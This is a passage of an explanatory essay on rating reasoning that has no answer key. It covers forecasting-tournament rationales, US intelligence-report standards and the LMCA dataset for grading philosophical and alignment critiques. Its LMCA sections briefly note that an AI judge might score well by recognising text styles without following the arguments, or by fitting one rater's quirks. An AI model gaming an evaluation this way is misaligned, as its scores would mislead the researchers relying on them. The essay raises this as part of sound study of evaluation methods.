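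The formula was also fitted to three seasons of results, while the raters were applying a fixed checklist and trying to judge usefulness. A rationale can give readers useful facts even if its writer derives an inaccurate forecast from them. GPT-4o's training data ran to October 2023, long after the ACE questions had resolved, so it may have included some of the answers. This might have made the model less likely to rate a confident prediction as overconfident when the predicted event had happened.

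The scores are only moderately stable. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on the markers with a kappa of 0.59. In a test on 500 rationales, GPT-4o gave the same score only 59.6% of the time when it considered each marker separately instead of all sixty together. When it considered only the marker for a mismatch between probability and rationale, GPT-4o gave 497 of the 500 the highest score, so even a clear written definition did not settle what the model counted as a mismatch.

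Similar caution applies to the individual weights. "Extreme Confidence" has a large negative weight, but "Inevitable or Impossible", which covers very similar language, has a large positive one. When markers overlap this much, the formula can predict well even if its individual weights don't show which habits of reasoning are good.

### What the raters rewarded

Human ratings were much easier to predict than accuracy. A formula using the markers and the rationale's length correlated with the average rating at 0.74. Apart from length, the best single predictor was whether the rationale was mostly verifiable facts, which correlated with ratings at 0.64.

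Raters generally liked features that go with accuracy. They preferred concrete, factual rationales that took account of timing, and they disliked rationales that were vague or relied on gut feeling. But they may have misjudged how much each feature mattered. Karvetski and colleagues fitted one regression to the ratings and another to accuracy, and the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.06. Length had the largest weight in the ratings regression but a small negative weight in the accuracy regression. "Extreme Confidence" had the largest weight in the accuracy regression and almost none in the ratings regression.

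It may be reasonable to reward length when the rubric asks about usefulness, since a longer rationale usually contains more information. *Assessing objective recommendation quality through political forecasting* (Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2017) tests usefulness more directly, measuring how comments affected readers instead of how accurate their writers were. It compared users' ratings of comments in an online forecasting system with whether the comments influenced other people's decisions and whether they improved them. Readers were partly mistaken about what helped them. They favoured comments about business dealings and material things, but those comments were no more useful by the objective measures. Comments that improved forecasts tended to contain more complex sentences.

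### Human ratings did better in a second dataset

Karvetski and colleagues repeated the comparison with data from Team Dynamics, an experiment on how discussion affects forecasting. The 24 questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Participants forecast quantities instead of the probability of an event, giving a median and a range. They later rated, from 1 to 5, how helpful other people's rationales were for updating their own forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues removed very short rationales and those with fewer than three ratings, leaving 42,809. They then applied the formula from the ACE data without refitting it.

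This time the human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than the markers did. The table gives the correlations with accuracy in both datasets.

| Dataset | What was predicted | Number | Human ratings | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | Single forecasts | 5,190 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| ACE | Forecasters | 141 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Team Dynamics | Single forecasts | 42,809 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
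| Team Dynamics | Forecasters | 2,221 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The result of 0.19 is good evidence against concluding from the ACE data that people can't recognise reasoning that leads to accurate forecasts. Long rationales still received higher ratings (a correlation of 0.53 with the square root of length), so a preference for length doesn't make ratings worthless. The raters also noticed things that the markers didn't capture. Ratings and markers correlated at only 0.26, which implies that a regression using both would reach about 0.22, higher than either alone. The same calculation for the ACE data gives 0.23, no better than the markers alone.

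Nobody has tested why the ratings did so much better the second time. Raters may find it easier to say whether a rationale would change their own forecast than to apply a long checklist. The outcomes were also more informative, because a forecast of a quantity can be scored by how close it was, while the score for a yes-or-no forecast depends more on luck. The markers were at a disadvantage that they didn't have in the ACE data, because Karvetski and colleagues had fitted the formula to a different kind of forecast.

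The difference between 0.19 and 0.16 is statistically significant in their analysis (p < 0.001), but the p-value probably overstates the certainty, because all the forecasts on a question depend on the same outcome and there were only 24 questions. A different set of questions could easily reverse such a small difference. The ACE comparison, with 87 questions, has the same problem, although the gap there is much larger.

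For forecasters, the markers did better in both datasets. The difference was clear in the Team Dynamics data. In the ACE data, it was not statistically significant among the 141 people with ten or more rated rationales (p = 0.097), but it became clearer when Karvetski and colleagues included people with fewer.

### Weak reasoning is easier to find than the best

Both measures were most informative among the lowest-scoring rationales. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the rated ACE rationales into nine equal groups by rating. Forecasts in the lowest group did worse than the crowd by an average of 0.10, and those in the third-lowest by 0.05. Within the middle third and within the top third, higher ratings did not go with detectably better forecasts. When the rationales were grouped by the markers instead, the deficit fell from 0.18 in the lowest group to 0.05 in the third-lowest, and forecasts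 improved much less across the higher groups.

Part of this comes from how the measure works. If the crowd has a Brier score of 0.04 on a question, a forecaster can beat it by at most 0.04 but can lose by as much as 0.96. Very bad forecasts therefore stand out more than very good ones.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Karvetski and colleagues scored the Team Dynamics forecasts by rank, so scores could vary as much among the best forecasts as among the worst. Marker scores still distinguished poor forecasts from average ones much better than good ones from the best. Human ratings were also most informative in the bottom third, but the difference was smaller, and higher ratings went with greater accuracy in the middle and top thirds too.

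Cortes and Lawrence similarly concluded that conference reviewers seemed able to recognise poor papers but not the best ones. A low rating is therefore better evidence of weak reasoning than a high rating is of excellent reasoning.

The asymmetry limits how people can use the scores. Karvetski and colleagues took the first thirty forecasts on each question and tested whether combining only some of them would improve the group's forecast. Keeping the forecasts with the best marker scores helped little, especially when they combined forecasts by taking the median, which already reduces the influence of bad outliers. Selecting people helped more than selecting individual forecasts, and the best criteria for selecting people were past accuracy and average marker scores.

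### Does better-looking reasoning make forecasts more accurate?

All these correlations could arise because skilled people both write good rationales and make good forecasts. If so, teaching someone to write in the approved way might raise their ratings without improving their accuracy.

In a randomised experiment within ACE, the organisers trained some forecasters in probability, including how to use similar past cases and avoid common biases, and gave others no training. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 trained newcomers with 199 untrained ones. The trained group wrote longer rationales and, after an adjustment for length, scored higher on five markers, including "Statistical Reasoning" and "Fact Based". But the two groups' accuracy was almost identical, at −0.12 and −0.13 on the season-long scale.

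With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed an improvement of up to about 0.2 standard deviations, so the training may still have helped. More importantly, of the five markers that the training raised, "Statistical Reasoning" has a tiny weight in the fitted formula and the other four have none. The training had no clear effect on the markers with the largest weights, such as whether a probability fits its rationale, so the formula would not have predicted much improvement.

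The experiment shows that rationales can come to look better by a sensible standard without any visible gain in accuracy. Most forecasting experts would recommend the habit of "Statistical Reasoning", and the people who wrote the markers had predicted that it would go with accuracy.

### Rating intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies rely heavily on written reasoning, and the United States has official standards for it. Congress called for them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons. Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 203 followed in 2007. It has contained nine standards since a 2015 update, according to the National Intelligence University (2024). Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives.

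Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, separate three assumptions behind the belief that these standards improve intelligence: that different people can apply the standards consistently, that reports meeting them contain good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgements. The first assumption is about reliability and the other two are about validity, but a rubric could satisfy either of those two without satisfying the other.

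They tested the first two with students who had no intelligence training, using a slightly simplified version of the rubric that official evaluators use. In the first experiment, 41 students scored 27 reports on invented intelligence problems after reading the rubric for about half an hour. The average of three students' scores had an intraclass correlation (ICC) of only 0.29. In the second experiment, 36 other students first practised on a sample report in small groups. The ICC rose to 0.61, and the correlation between students' scores and experts' ratings of the same reports rose from 0.29 to 0.61.

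These results are encouraging but very uncertain. The second ICC comes from ten reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.10 to 0.89. Marcoci and colleagues also chose those reports because students had disagreed about them most in the first experiment. Some of that disagreement was probably due to chance, so agreement would have tended to rise even without practice. The experts were members of the research team that built the platform used to write the reports, and agreement with them shows that two groups of raters gave similar ratings, not that the ratings matched an outcome.

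A larger experiment at the University of Melbourne gives much firmer estimates of reliability. Fifteen people who had experience marking essays, and who all had or were studying for a research degree, spent two hours discussing the rubric and practising on sample reports. Each then scored the same 64 reports over four days, in random order and without conferring.

| Raters averaged | ICC | 95% confidence interval |
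|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.42 to 0.80 |
| 15 | 0.90 | 0.85 to 0.94 |

By the usual rule of thumb, the reliability of one rater is poor and that of three is good. The researchers recommended at least three raters per report. Dropping one criterion, the effective use of visual information, would also have raised the reliability of three raters to 0.76, about the same gain as doubling the number of raters.

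The raters' comments give reasons to doubt the second assumption even when agreement is high. Some complained of "box-ticking", because a report could earn marks for having the right headings or mentioning a source, however weak the evidence. One said a report could score very well without answering the question. Others felt that the rubric penalised analysts more for making a mistake when explaining a probability than for not explaining it at all. One criterion is called "Makes accurate judgments and assessments", but its three levels describe only whether a judgement is unclear, conditional or unconditional.

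Neither the student experiments nor the Melbourne one tested the third assumption. Marcoci and colleagues quote Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, two psychologists who study forecasting, who call the agencies' reliance on it "a massive institutional bet". The tournament ratings are some of the closest evidence on whether that bet is sound. A single rater was about as reliable in the ACE tournament as in Melbourne, and averaging made both sets of ratings reliable. But the averaged ACE ratings were almost no help in predicting which individual forecasts would be accurate. The Team Dynamics ratings were more helpful, so the bet isn't hopeless, but an agency can't tell from its raters' agreement whether its ratings are more like those from ACE or those from Team Dynamics.

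It could find out by recording how its judgements turn out, though some psychologists have warned that holding people responsible for outcomes makes their judgement worse. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues tested this in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) by randomly assigning more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability in a ten-month tournament. They found that accountability for outcomes had long-term benefits when conditions were uncertain and changing.

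## How have arguments about AI alignment been graded?

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, often can't wait for events to test their judgements, as intelligence agencies can. A plan for controlling systems much more capable than people might not get a real test until failure would be disastrous, so for now researchers have to choose between plans mostly by argument.

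The most detailed public attempt to grade such arguments is probably Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), the dataset that contains the housing case and Aunt Dahlia's beliefs. Its main raters work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. LMCA also covers decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics. In an early version, only a small minority of the critiques were about AI safety or decision theory, and the agreement figures below cover all topics together.

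### Why grade arguments instead of conclusions?

Cooper and colleagues want AI models to get better at what they call conceptual questions, such as whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. These questions have no answer key or widely accepted method for settling them, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Even so, Cooper and colleagues think raters can often tell how much a particular objection weakens a particular case for utilitarianism.

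They stress that raters need to see an argument in context. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it breaks down when the amount of happiness is infinite. If Alice didn't mention infinity, Bob has a good point that is hard to dispute. If she limited her proposal to finite cases, his objection is almost irrelevant. Bob might instead use the trolley problem to argue that people care about more than consequences. That objection is more central, but it relies on intuition, and it is much weaker if Alice has already dealt with her theory's counterintuitive results. Raters can make all these judgments without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

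The evidence for this view is partly historical. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on opposite sides often recognise the same arguments as important, and textbooks concentrate on those arguments. This gives only modest support, because a utilitarian and a critic of utilitarianism can both put the trolley problem in a textbook and still disagree widely about how strong it is.

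Cooper and colleagues also assume that rating arguments helps people reach conclusions, since people usually do so by considering arguments. That is plausible, but a set of scores doesn't determine a verdict by itself. For example, five critiques that each refute a fifth of a position might all attack the same fifth.

### Positions and critiques

The September 2025 version of LMCA had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions. The team adapted 168 positions from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Another 68 came mostly from language models, and the rest from volunteers' philosophy coursework, other datasets and the team itself. Models also wrote about half the critiques.

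The team chose some of these critiques to be difficult for AI judges. It had models write many critiques, asked its best judges to score them, and kept those on which the judges disagreed most, along with some that the judges had rated highly, whether rightly or wrongly. This makes LMCA a harder test, but it also makes AI judges look worse relative to people than they would on ordinary critiques, because nobody selected critiques for having divided or fooled the human raters.

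A rater typically spends 5 to 15 minutes on a short position and critique. Except in some early ratings, raters couldn't see where a critique came from.

### The seven dimensions

Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater scores |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
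| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a reader can work out what the critique means, after some effort |
| Dead weight | How much of the critique contributes nothing to its argument |
| Single issue | Whether the critique keeps to one objection |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

The rubric defines centrality and strength as changes in belief. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would establish Z, so Z has a 75% chance. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall to 50%, a drop of a third. A critique that attacks only X therefore has a centrality of about 0.33. Its strength depends on how well it refutes X. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, a reader who began fully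 convinced should end up 75% confident.

Raters are supposed to imagine being a reader who found the position compelling and hasn't yet thought of any objections. A rater who has known an objection for years should therefore give it as much credit as if it were new. Appeals to authority don't count toward a critique's strength, and a critique that only states its disagreement should score low.

In one of the rubric's examples, from AI safety, the position is that AI agents are potentially very dangerous because they can remember everything. The critique describes an agent that remembers a lot but isn't dangerous. This may be fairly strong against the claim that perfect memory always makes an agent dangerous, but the position doesn't include that claim, so the critique's centrality is very low.

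Raters normally reduce a critique's strength somewhat if a small, obvious change to the position would avoid the critique. They make an exception when the position proposes a method or an experiment, so a critique that finds a loophole in an alignment technique can score highly even if the loophole is easy to close. This is reasonable if the aim is to reward people for finding flaws, but it means that someone choosing between alignment plans can't treat a high-scoring critique as a reason to abandon the plan.

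### Why strength and centrality count only as a product

Raters often can't say whether a critique is weak against a central claim or strong against a minor one. For example, one LMCA position recommends approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, partly because voters can be honest without thinking strategically. One critique is that voters still have to think strategically. If Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C, her most natural vote is for both A and B. But if she is confident that C will lose and worries that B might beat A, she should vote only for A.

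This critique could be read as a partly successful attack on approval voting as a whole, or as a very successful attack on one of its supposed advantages. Emery Cooper, who supplied most of LMCA's ratings, gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rater gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Their strength scores differ by 0.27, but the products of centrality and strength are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35. Comparing a judge with either rater on strength alone would mostly measure how each had divided the same opinion between centrality and strength.

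The rubric also relies on the product of centrality and strength to handle failed objections. A critique that refutes a claim with a centrality of 0.5 has a product of 0.5. If its writer adds a failed attack on the rest of the position, centrality rises to 1 but strength falls to 0.5, so the product stays the same. The failed attack lowers the critique's correctness instead.

### The is/ought example

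The position about Aunt Dahlia, which tries to derive an "ought" from an "is", shows how these rules work. The bad critique is that the first premise already contains the "ought". All three raters gave this critique 1 for centrality, because the position would collapse if a premise were a moral claim, but only 0 to 0.10 for strength, because the first premise just reports a belief.

Another critique targets the second premise. For the argument to work, "all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true" has to imply that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, and that is already a moral claim. All three raters gave this critique 1 for both centrality and strength, and their overall scores were 0.95, 1 and 1.

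This is good evidence that people can agree about arguments without settling the debate behind them. A rater could give these scores and still believe that some other argument gets from "is" to "ought". But the case is unusually favourable, because the whole position is three lines of logic and the bad critique makes an identifiable mistake. Even here, the position includes the defence that its second premise only concerns whether certain beliefs are true. The raters evidently rejected that defence, and a philosopher who accepted it would give the second critique a much lower score.

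### Scoring a judge against the raters

Averaging a judge's squared errors, the obvious way to test it, rewards caution too much. Suppose every reference rating is 0 or 1 and a judge is right 80% of the time. It can cut its average squared error from 0.20 to 0.16 by answering 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0 and 1. In 2025, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than they would have had by giving every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3.

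Cooper and colleagues therefore use a measure called the weighted pairwise ranking error, which depends only on how the judge orders critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques:

- if the judge prefers the same critique as the rater, the loss is 0
- if the judge gives both the same score, the loss is half the gap between the rater's two overall scores
- if the judge prefers the other critique, the loss is the whole gap

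They average the losses over all the pairs for a position, and then over positions. If the rater's scores are 0.45 and 0.43, the loss for reversing them is only 0.02, which makes sense because such a small gap may be noise. The loss for reversing the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, which Cooper scored 0 and 1, is 1.

OpenAI's GPT-5, the best judge in the 2025 tests, had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Random guessing loses half the available weight on average, so a judge that reversed every pair would have an error of about 0.35. GPT-5 therefore lost about 23% of the available weight.

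Ranking can hide serious mistakes, however. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument 0.9. If it had given the good one 0.95, its ranking error on that pair would have been zero. Cooper and colleagues also use a second measure that counts absolute scores:

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

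Each term is the absolute difference between the judge's score and the rater's. If the rater gave a clarity score below 0.5, only overall and clarity count, each with half the weight, because the other scores mean little when the rater can't understand the critique. Against Cooper's ratings of the bad critique, Opus 4 was off by 0.9 on overall, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.73.

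### How closely did the raters agree?

Cooper and colleagues tested their ratings on the 52 critiques that raters later discussed for seven to eight hours, a random selection covering 19 positions. Four raters scored all 52, a fifth scored 43 and a sixth scored 23, all without seeing anyone else's ratings first. The table shows how far raters and GPT-5 were from the average of the final ratings, using the second measure.

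| | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six raters scored |
|---|---|---|
| Raters before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Raters after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

These figures make the raters look closer to the target than they were. The paper describes the target only as the average final rating, which presumably includes each rater's own scores. If a rater is 0.4 away from the average of three colleagues, adding that rater's score to the average shrinks the distance to 0.3. With four to six raters, the distances after discussion would be 17–25% too small. Correcting for this raises them from 0.058–0.069 to about 0.07–0.09, which is still roughly half of GPT-5's distance. The correction for ratings before discussion is probably smaller, because raters later changed many of their scores.

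GPT-5 was also at a disadvantage because it hadn't taken part in the discussion that produced the target. A fairer test compares both GPT-5 and a second rater with Cooper's initial scores. On 209 critiques, Caspar Oesterheld's ratings had a loss of 0.139, while GPT-5's had 0.208. The losses were 0.159 for Alexander Kastner and 0.204 for GPT-5 on 127 critiques, and 0.151 for Chi Nguyen and 0.211 for GPT-5 on 103. The raters' losses were 22–33% lower than GPT-5's, a smaller advantage than in the table. Some of this advantage may also come from how the team selected critiques that were hard for judges.

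Rechecking accounted for much of the improvement in Cooper's scores. Before she saw or discussed the other raters' scores, she went back over most of her own, with the best judges' ratings available for comparison. Her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Her own scores probably count towards that average, but even a correction of a third would raise the second figure only to about 0.10. She thought looking again had helped much more than the judges' ratings. Some of her first ratings also dated from earlier versions of the rubric. Conformity can't explain this improvement, and a second look takes much less time than hours of meetings.

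### What discussion couldn't resolve

Three large disagreements remained, including the housing case. In another, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible, and the third was about an intuition.

In that case, the position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom, because people become unfree only when someone else actively interferes. The critique uses the example of two people without legs, one born that way and one whose legs a government removed at birth. Its objection is that it seems odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree, when both have lived with the same constraint. Three raters gave this critique overall scores of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, but Cooper gave it 0.35. They differed even more on correctness, where the three gave it 0.90 to 0.95 and Cooper gave it 0.34.

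Under the rubric, raters should judge claims about what is intuitive by combining their own reaction with a guess about the average person's. That can't fully separate the argument from its conclusion. Someone who thinks freedom is about interference will probably find the two cases different, and so find the critique weak. Cooper and colleagues accept that intuitions and conclusions are often linked this way. Raters face a similar difficulty when a position openly rests on a disputed view, such as the existence of God, and the critique simply disputes that view.

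Differences of interpretation caused much more trouble than opposed conclusions did. The rubric may explain why. Raters can set aside their own conclusions by imagining a convinced reader, but they must decide what the position means before they can score a critique. One position is a blog post by Oesterheld about self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. Raters debated whether the post mainly argues that the topic matters even to pragmatists, or whether it also defends pragmatism. An attack on a pragmatist assumption is much more central if the post defends pragmatism.

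The rubric can also turn a small difference of interpretation into a large difference in scores. When a position is ambiguous, raters should give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst, so a critique that refutes one reading but not another equally plausible one should score very low. Two raters who both prefer the first reading can therefore give very different scores if only one of them finds the second plausible enough to count.

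Cooper and colleagues think these problems support their claim that context makes arguments easier to rate. A longer position would leave less doubt about what it means and what its author already knows, and a more detailed critique would leave less for a generous rater to fill in. This seems right, but the test hasn't shown that disagreement about conclusions leaves ratings unaffected. The paper describes one critique where the raters disagreed about the conclusion but largely agreed on the critique's strength. All four main raters co-authored the dataset, and they may not disagree about much. Cooper and colleagues concede that other raters might have produced different results. For arguments about alignment, a panel that included people who think the risks from AI are exaggerated would be a much harder test.

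### One main rater and a small team

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 LMCA had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques, with 2,140 ratings. Cooper had rated all but 16 of the critiques. There are only 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 critiques (54%) have just one rating. In 2025 the team said it would probably get second ratings for more critiques. It added ratings from other people, but the average number of ratings per critique fell from 1.53 to 1.46.

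For most of the dataset, then, ground truth is one person's opinion. Other researchers have used it that way in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), which scores models on 747 LMCA critiques by comparing them with a single reference rater. If Cooper is unusually hard to persuade with thought experiments, as the case of the two people without legs might suggest, a judge that shares this trait will look more accurate than one that doesn't.

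The team answers that the other raters come reasonably close to Cooper's scores, and closer than any model had in 2025. Her ratings therefore aren't eccentric by her colleagues' standards, but this doesn't show whether outside philosophers or alignment researchers would agree, because people who work together and have discussed the same rubric may share mistakes as well as skills.

Discussion could increase such shared errors. The instruction to change scores only for substantive reasons helps, and the dataset keeps each rater's original scores, so researchers can compare ratings from before and after discussion. But the test had only one panel. The NIH panels also agreed much more after discussion, yet their agreement with other panels did not improve. Nobody will know how much of the agreement on LMCA would extend to another group until a second one discusses the same critiques.

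Hiding the source of a critique works only partly, because raters can often tell that a language model wrote it and may then read it less charitably. Members of the team rated most of the models' critiques as weak and almost all of the long critiques that the team wrote as strong. Cooper and colleagues mention that models sometimes seem to make a correct point "by accident" and then misunderstand it. A rater might be more forgiving of the same text from a colleague.

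Cooper and colleagues also suspect that a judge could do well on LMCA by recognising these styles without following the arguments. At least one judge wasn't doing this before training. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports how Qwen 3.6-27B, a Chinese open-weight model, scored critiques that the human expert had given 0.1 or less. It gave 0.9 or higher to 29% of the 58 model-written critiques and 10% of the 42 human-written ones. So it was too generous to models' critiques, perhaps because they are fluent and confident. The team had also selected critiques that judges tended to overrate, which may have contributed. A model trained on the ratings could still learn to mark critiques down for sounding model-written.

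### The ceiling of 85

In 2026 the team began reporting LMCA results as a correlation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the score as 100 times the Pearson correlation between a judge's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings. Unlike the ranking error, this measure also uses positions with only one critique. But it compares critiques across positions, so a judge can raise its score by recognising which kinds of text tend to be rated highly.

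The team estimates that a perfect judge would score about 85 because the human ratings are noisy. If the team used the classical formula, in which the ceiling is the square root of the reference ratings' reliability, then that reliability is 0.85², or about 0.72. This is very high for ratings that mostly come from one person. A single NIH reviewer's reliability was about 0.34, and pairs of raters in the ACE tournament correlated at 0.33. But LMCA's raters spent longer on each short text and used a much more detailed rubric. The dataset also contains many obviously bad critiques, which widen the range of quality and raise the correlation.

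The team says it based its estimate on agreement between raters but gives no formula, so the 0.72 is only an inference. In its 2025 paper, the team estimated a ceiling differently, by treating the average final rating as the truth and measuring how far Cooper's ratings were from it. A correlation calculated this way would overstate the ceiling, because the average includes Cooper's own scores. The table shows what 0.85 would mean under three possible methods, assuming raters make independent errors.

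| What the 0.85 might be | Reliability of one rater | Ceiling against one rater |
|---|---|---|
| The square root of one rater's reliability | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| The correlation between two raters | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| The correlation between one rater and an average of five that includes that rater | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The small sample adds uncertainty. If the estimate came from two raters' scores on the 52 critiques alone, the 95% confidence interval for a ceiling of 0.85 would run from about 0.75 to 0.91. More raters would narrow it. The team also planned in 2025 to add more difficult arguments, on which raters may agree less than they did on the 52 critiques.

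LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, a combined score for AI models. Another 20% measures whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent. The last 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, which have objectively correct answers. Epoch AI says they cover cases where an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents, such as its copies, will do. The three parts have ceilings of 85, 100 and 100, so the index has a ceiling of 91. The top score in August 2026 was 73.6, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Since neither of the other two parts can exceed 100, the model's LMCA score must have been at least 56.

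Judges have improved since the first tests. In a small evaluation for *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.050, compared with GPT-5's 0.080 in 2025, although the samples differed. Opus 4.8's error was higher, at 0.065, when it gave a rating immediately instead of reasoning first. In 2025, the extended "thinking" built into some models made little consistent difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Cooper and colleagues guessed that models had learned this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check, and that it didn't carry over to philosophical arguments.

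In August 2026 the team expected LMCA scores to start levelling off in about a year. A judge could score above 85 even if the estimated ceiling is correct, because that ceiling applies to a judge that tracks only what the raters have in common. Cooper is the only rater for more than half of the critiques, so a judge that learned her personal standards could exceed the ceiling without getting better at evaluating arguments. Comparing such a judge's scores with the other raters', where those exist, would help reveal this.

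## Who should rate, and how can raters be tested without an answer key?

Checking the judgement of Cooper, LMCA's main rater, would mean comparing her ratings with ratings known to be good, but anyone who had those wouldn't need hers. Plato raises the same problem in the *Charmides*, where Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes how scientists judge one another's authority. They either compare a colleague's opinions with their own, or ask third parties whose opinions they have already checked in that way. Both methods start from the scientist's own views, so the leader of a rating project who uses them will tend to choose raters who reason like the leader. Asking an outside expert to choose the raters raises the same problem, because somebody first has to choose that expert.

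### What a novice can go on

Goldman asks how a novice with no opinions worth relying on could choose between two experts who disagree. One option is to listen to them argue. The novice usually can't assess the technical premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman considers this a reasonable sign of expertise. A quick, smooth delivery is a much weaker sign, because well-coached witnesses have it too.

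The novice can also count how many other experts take each side, compare the two experts' credentials, and ask whether either has a stake in the answer. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of who is an expert. Today only an expert can say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see who was right. Novices can then place some trust in people the proven experts have trained or vouched for.

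Counting how many experts agree can overstate the evidence for a verdict, because some of them may simply be following others. A second expert's agreement is evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a colleague endorses 80% of the main rater's correct verdicts and 80% of the mistaken ones, the endorsements provide no evidence that a verdict is correct. If the colleague instead endorses 90% of the correct verdicts and 60% of the mistaken ones, each endorsement multiplies the odds that a verdict is correct by 1.5.

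If all the available experts belong to one school, most of this evidence loses its value. They would agree with one another, and their teachers would have given them credentials, whether or not the school was right. Debates between them never test their shared assumptions, although an outsider could help by raising objections that the school has never had to answer. Checking for interests only helps if some experts have an interest that others lack, and Goldman warns that a whole discipline can share a bias. Track records still work, because whether an eclipse happens doesn't depend on what astronomers believe. But non-verifiable reasoning has no such event to check against, so a project has to find a substitute.

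### Choosing by credentials or by agreement

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered the methods and facts the examiners consider fundamental. Credentials may still help in choosing people to rate arguments. Goldman distinguishes experts who know the right answers in a field from those who only know the evidence and arguments thoroughly. An expert of the second kind might be wrong about free will and still be good at recognising a weak argument about it.

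Dataset creators often choose raters for convenience. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets of rated arguments and recorded how their creators had chosen raters. Most commonly, in 22 datasets, the raters were students or other people who were available. Creators chose raters for their consistency with experts in 18 cases, for their own expertise in 16 and for their performance on earlier tasks in 8. They tried to balance the panel on a characteristic such as politics or gender in only 5.

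The choice of raters matters because different groups can reward different things. Romberg and colleagues compared ratings of the Dagstuhl arguments from the original experts, students and online crowd workers. Agreement on overall quality, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44 among the experts, 0.23 among the students and 0.14 among the crowd workers. Pooling the experts and students lowered it to 0.13. The experts' average ratings were almost unrelated to the students' but tended to rise with the crowd workers'. A developer who replaced the experts with students would therefore change what the ratings measure and also make them noisier.

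The 0.23 for students is well below the 0.41 that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues reported for the same quality. The gap may arise because the two analyses included different students, since Romberg and colleagues obtained ratings from all the students and the public release covers only some of them.

Projects can also select raters by how well they agree with the rest of the panel, and three dataset projects excluded people on these grounds. Suppose ten raters score a large set of critiques, and eight of them prize rigour while two prize insight. Scores correlate at 0.6 within each group and at 0 between the groups. The average correlation between two raters is 0.39, and the average of all ten raters' scores has a reliability of 0.86. If the project drops the two who prize insight, because they agree least with the others, the average correlation rises to 0.60 and the reliability to 0.92.

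The ratings now look better and cost less. But the panel's average, which used to correlate at 0.23 with what the insight school values, no longer tracks it at all. So a project that wanted to keep the full distribution of verdicts has lost one of its two schools.

The overall statistics would not have revealed whether the two dropped raters were careless, because the average correlation among the ten would have been 0.37 instead of 0.39 if those two had scored at random. The correlation between the two outliers is more useful, since it is 0.6 if they share a standard and 0 if they are both careless. A single outlier can't be checked this way, but the project can ask that person to score some critiques again. Romberg and colleagues object that excluding people for disagreeing with their peers treats diversity as an error. They are right about automatic exclusion, but a project that never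 excludes anyone will also keep the careless raters.

### Questions with known answers

Performance tests do not rely on other people's opinions. Roger Cooke, a specialist in risk analysis, developed the best-known method in the 1980s for experts who estimate uncertain quantities, such as how far melting ice will raise the sea. The analyst mixes the questions of interest with about ten or more seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, the expert gives a middle estimate and a 90% range, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the range and a 5% chance that it lies above.

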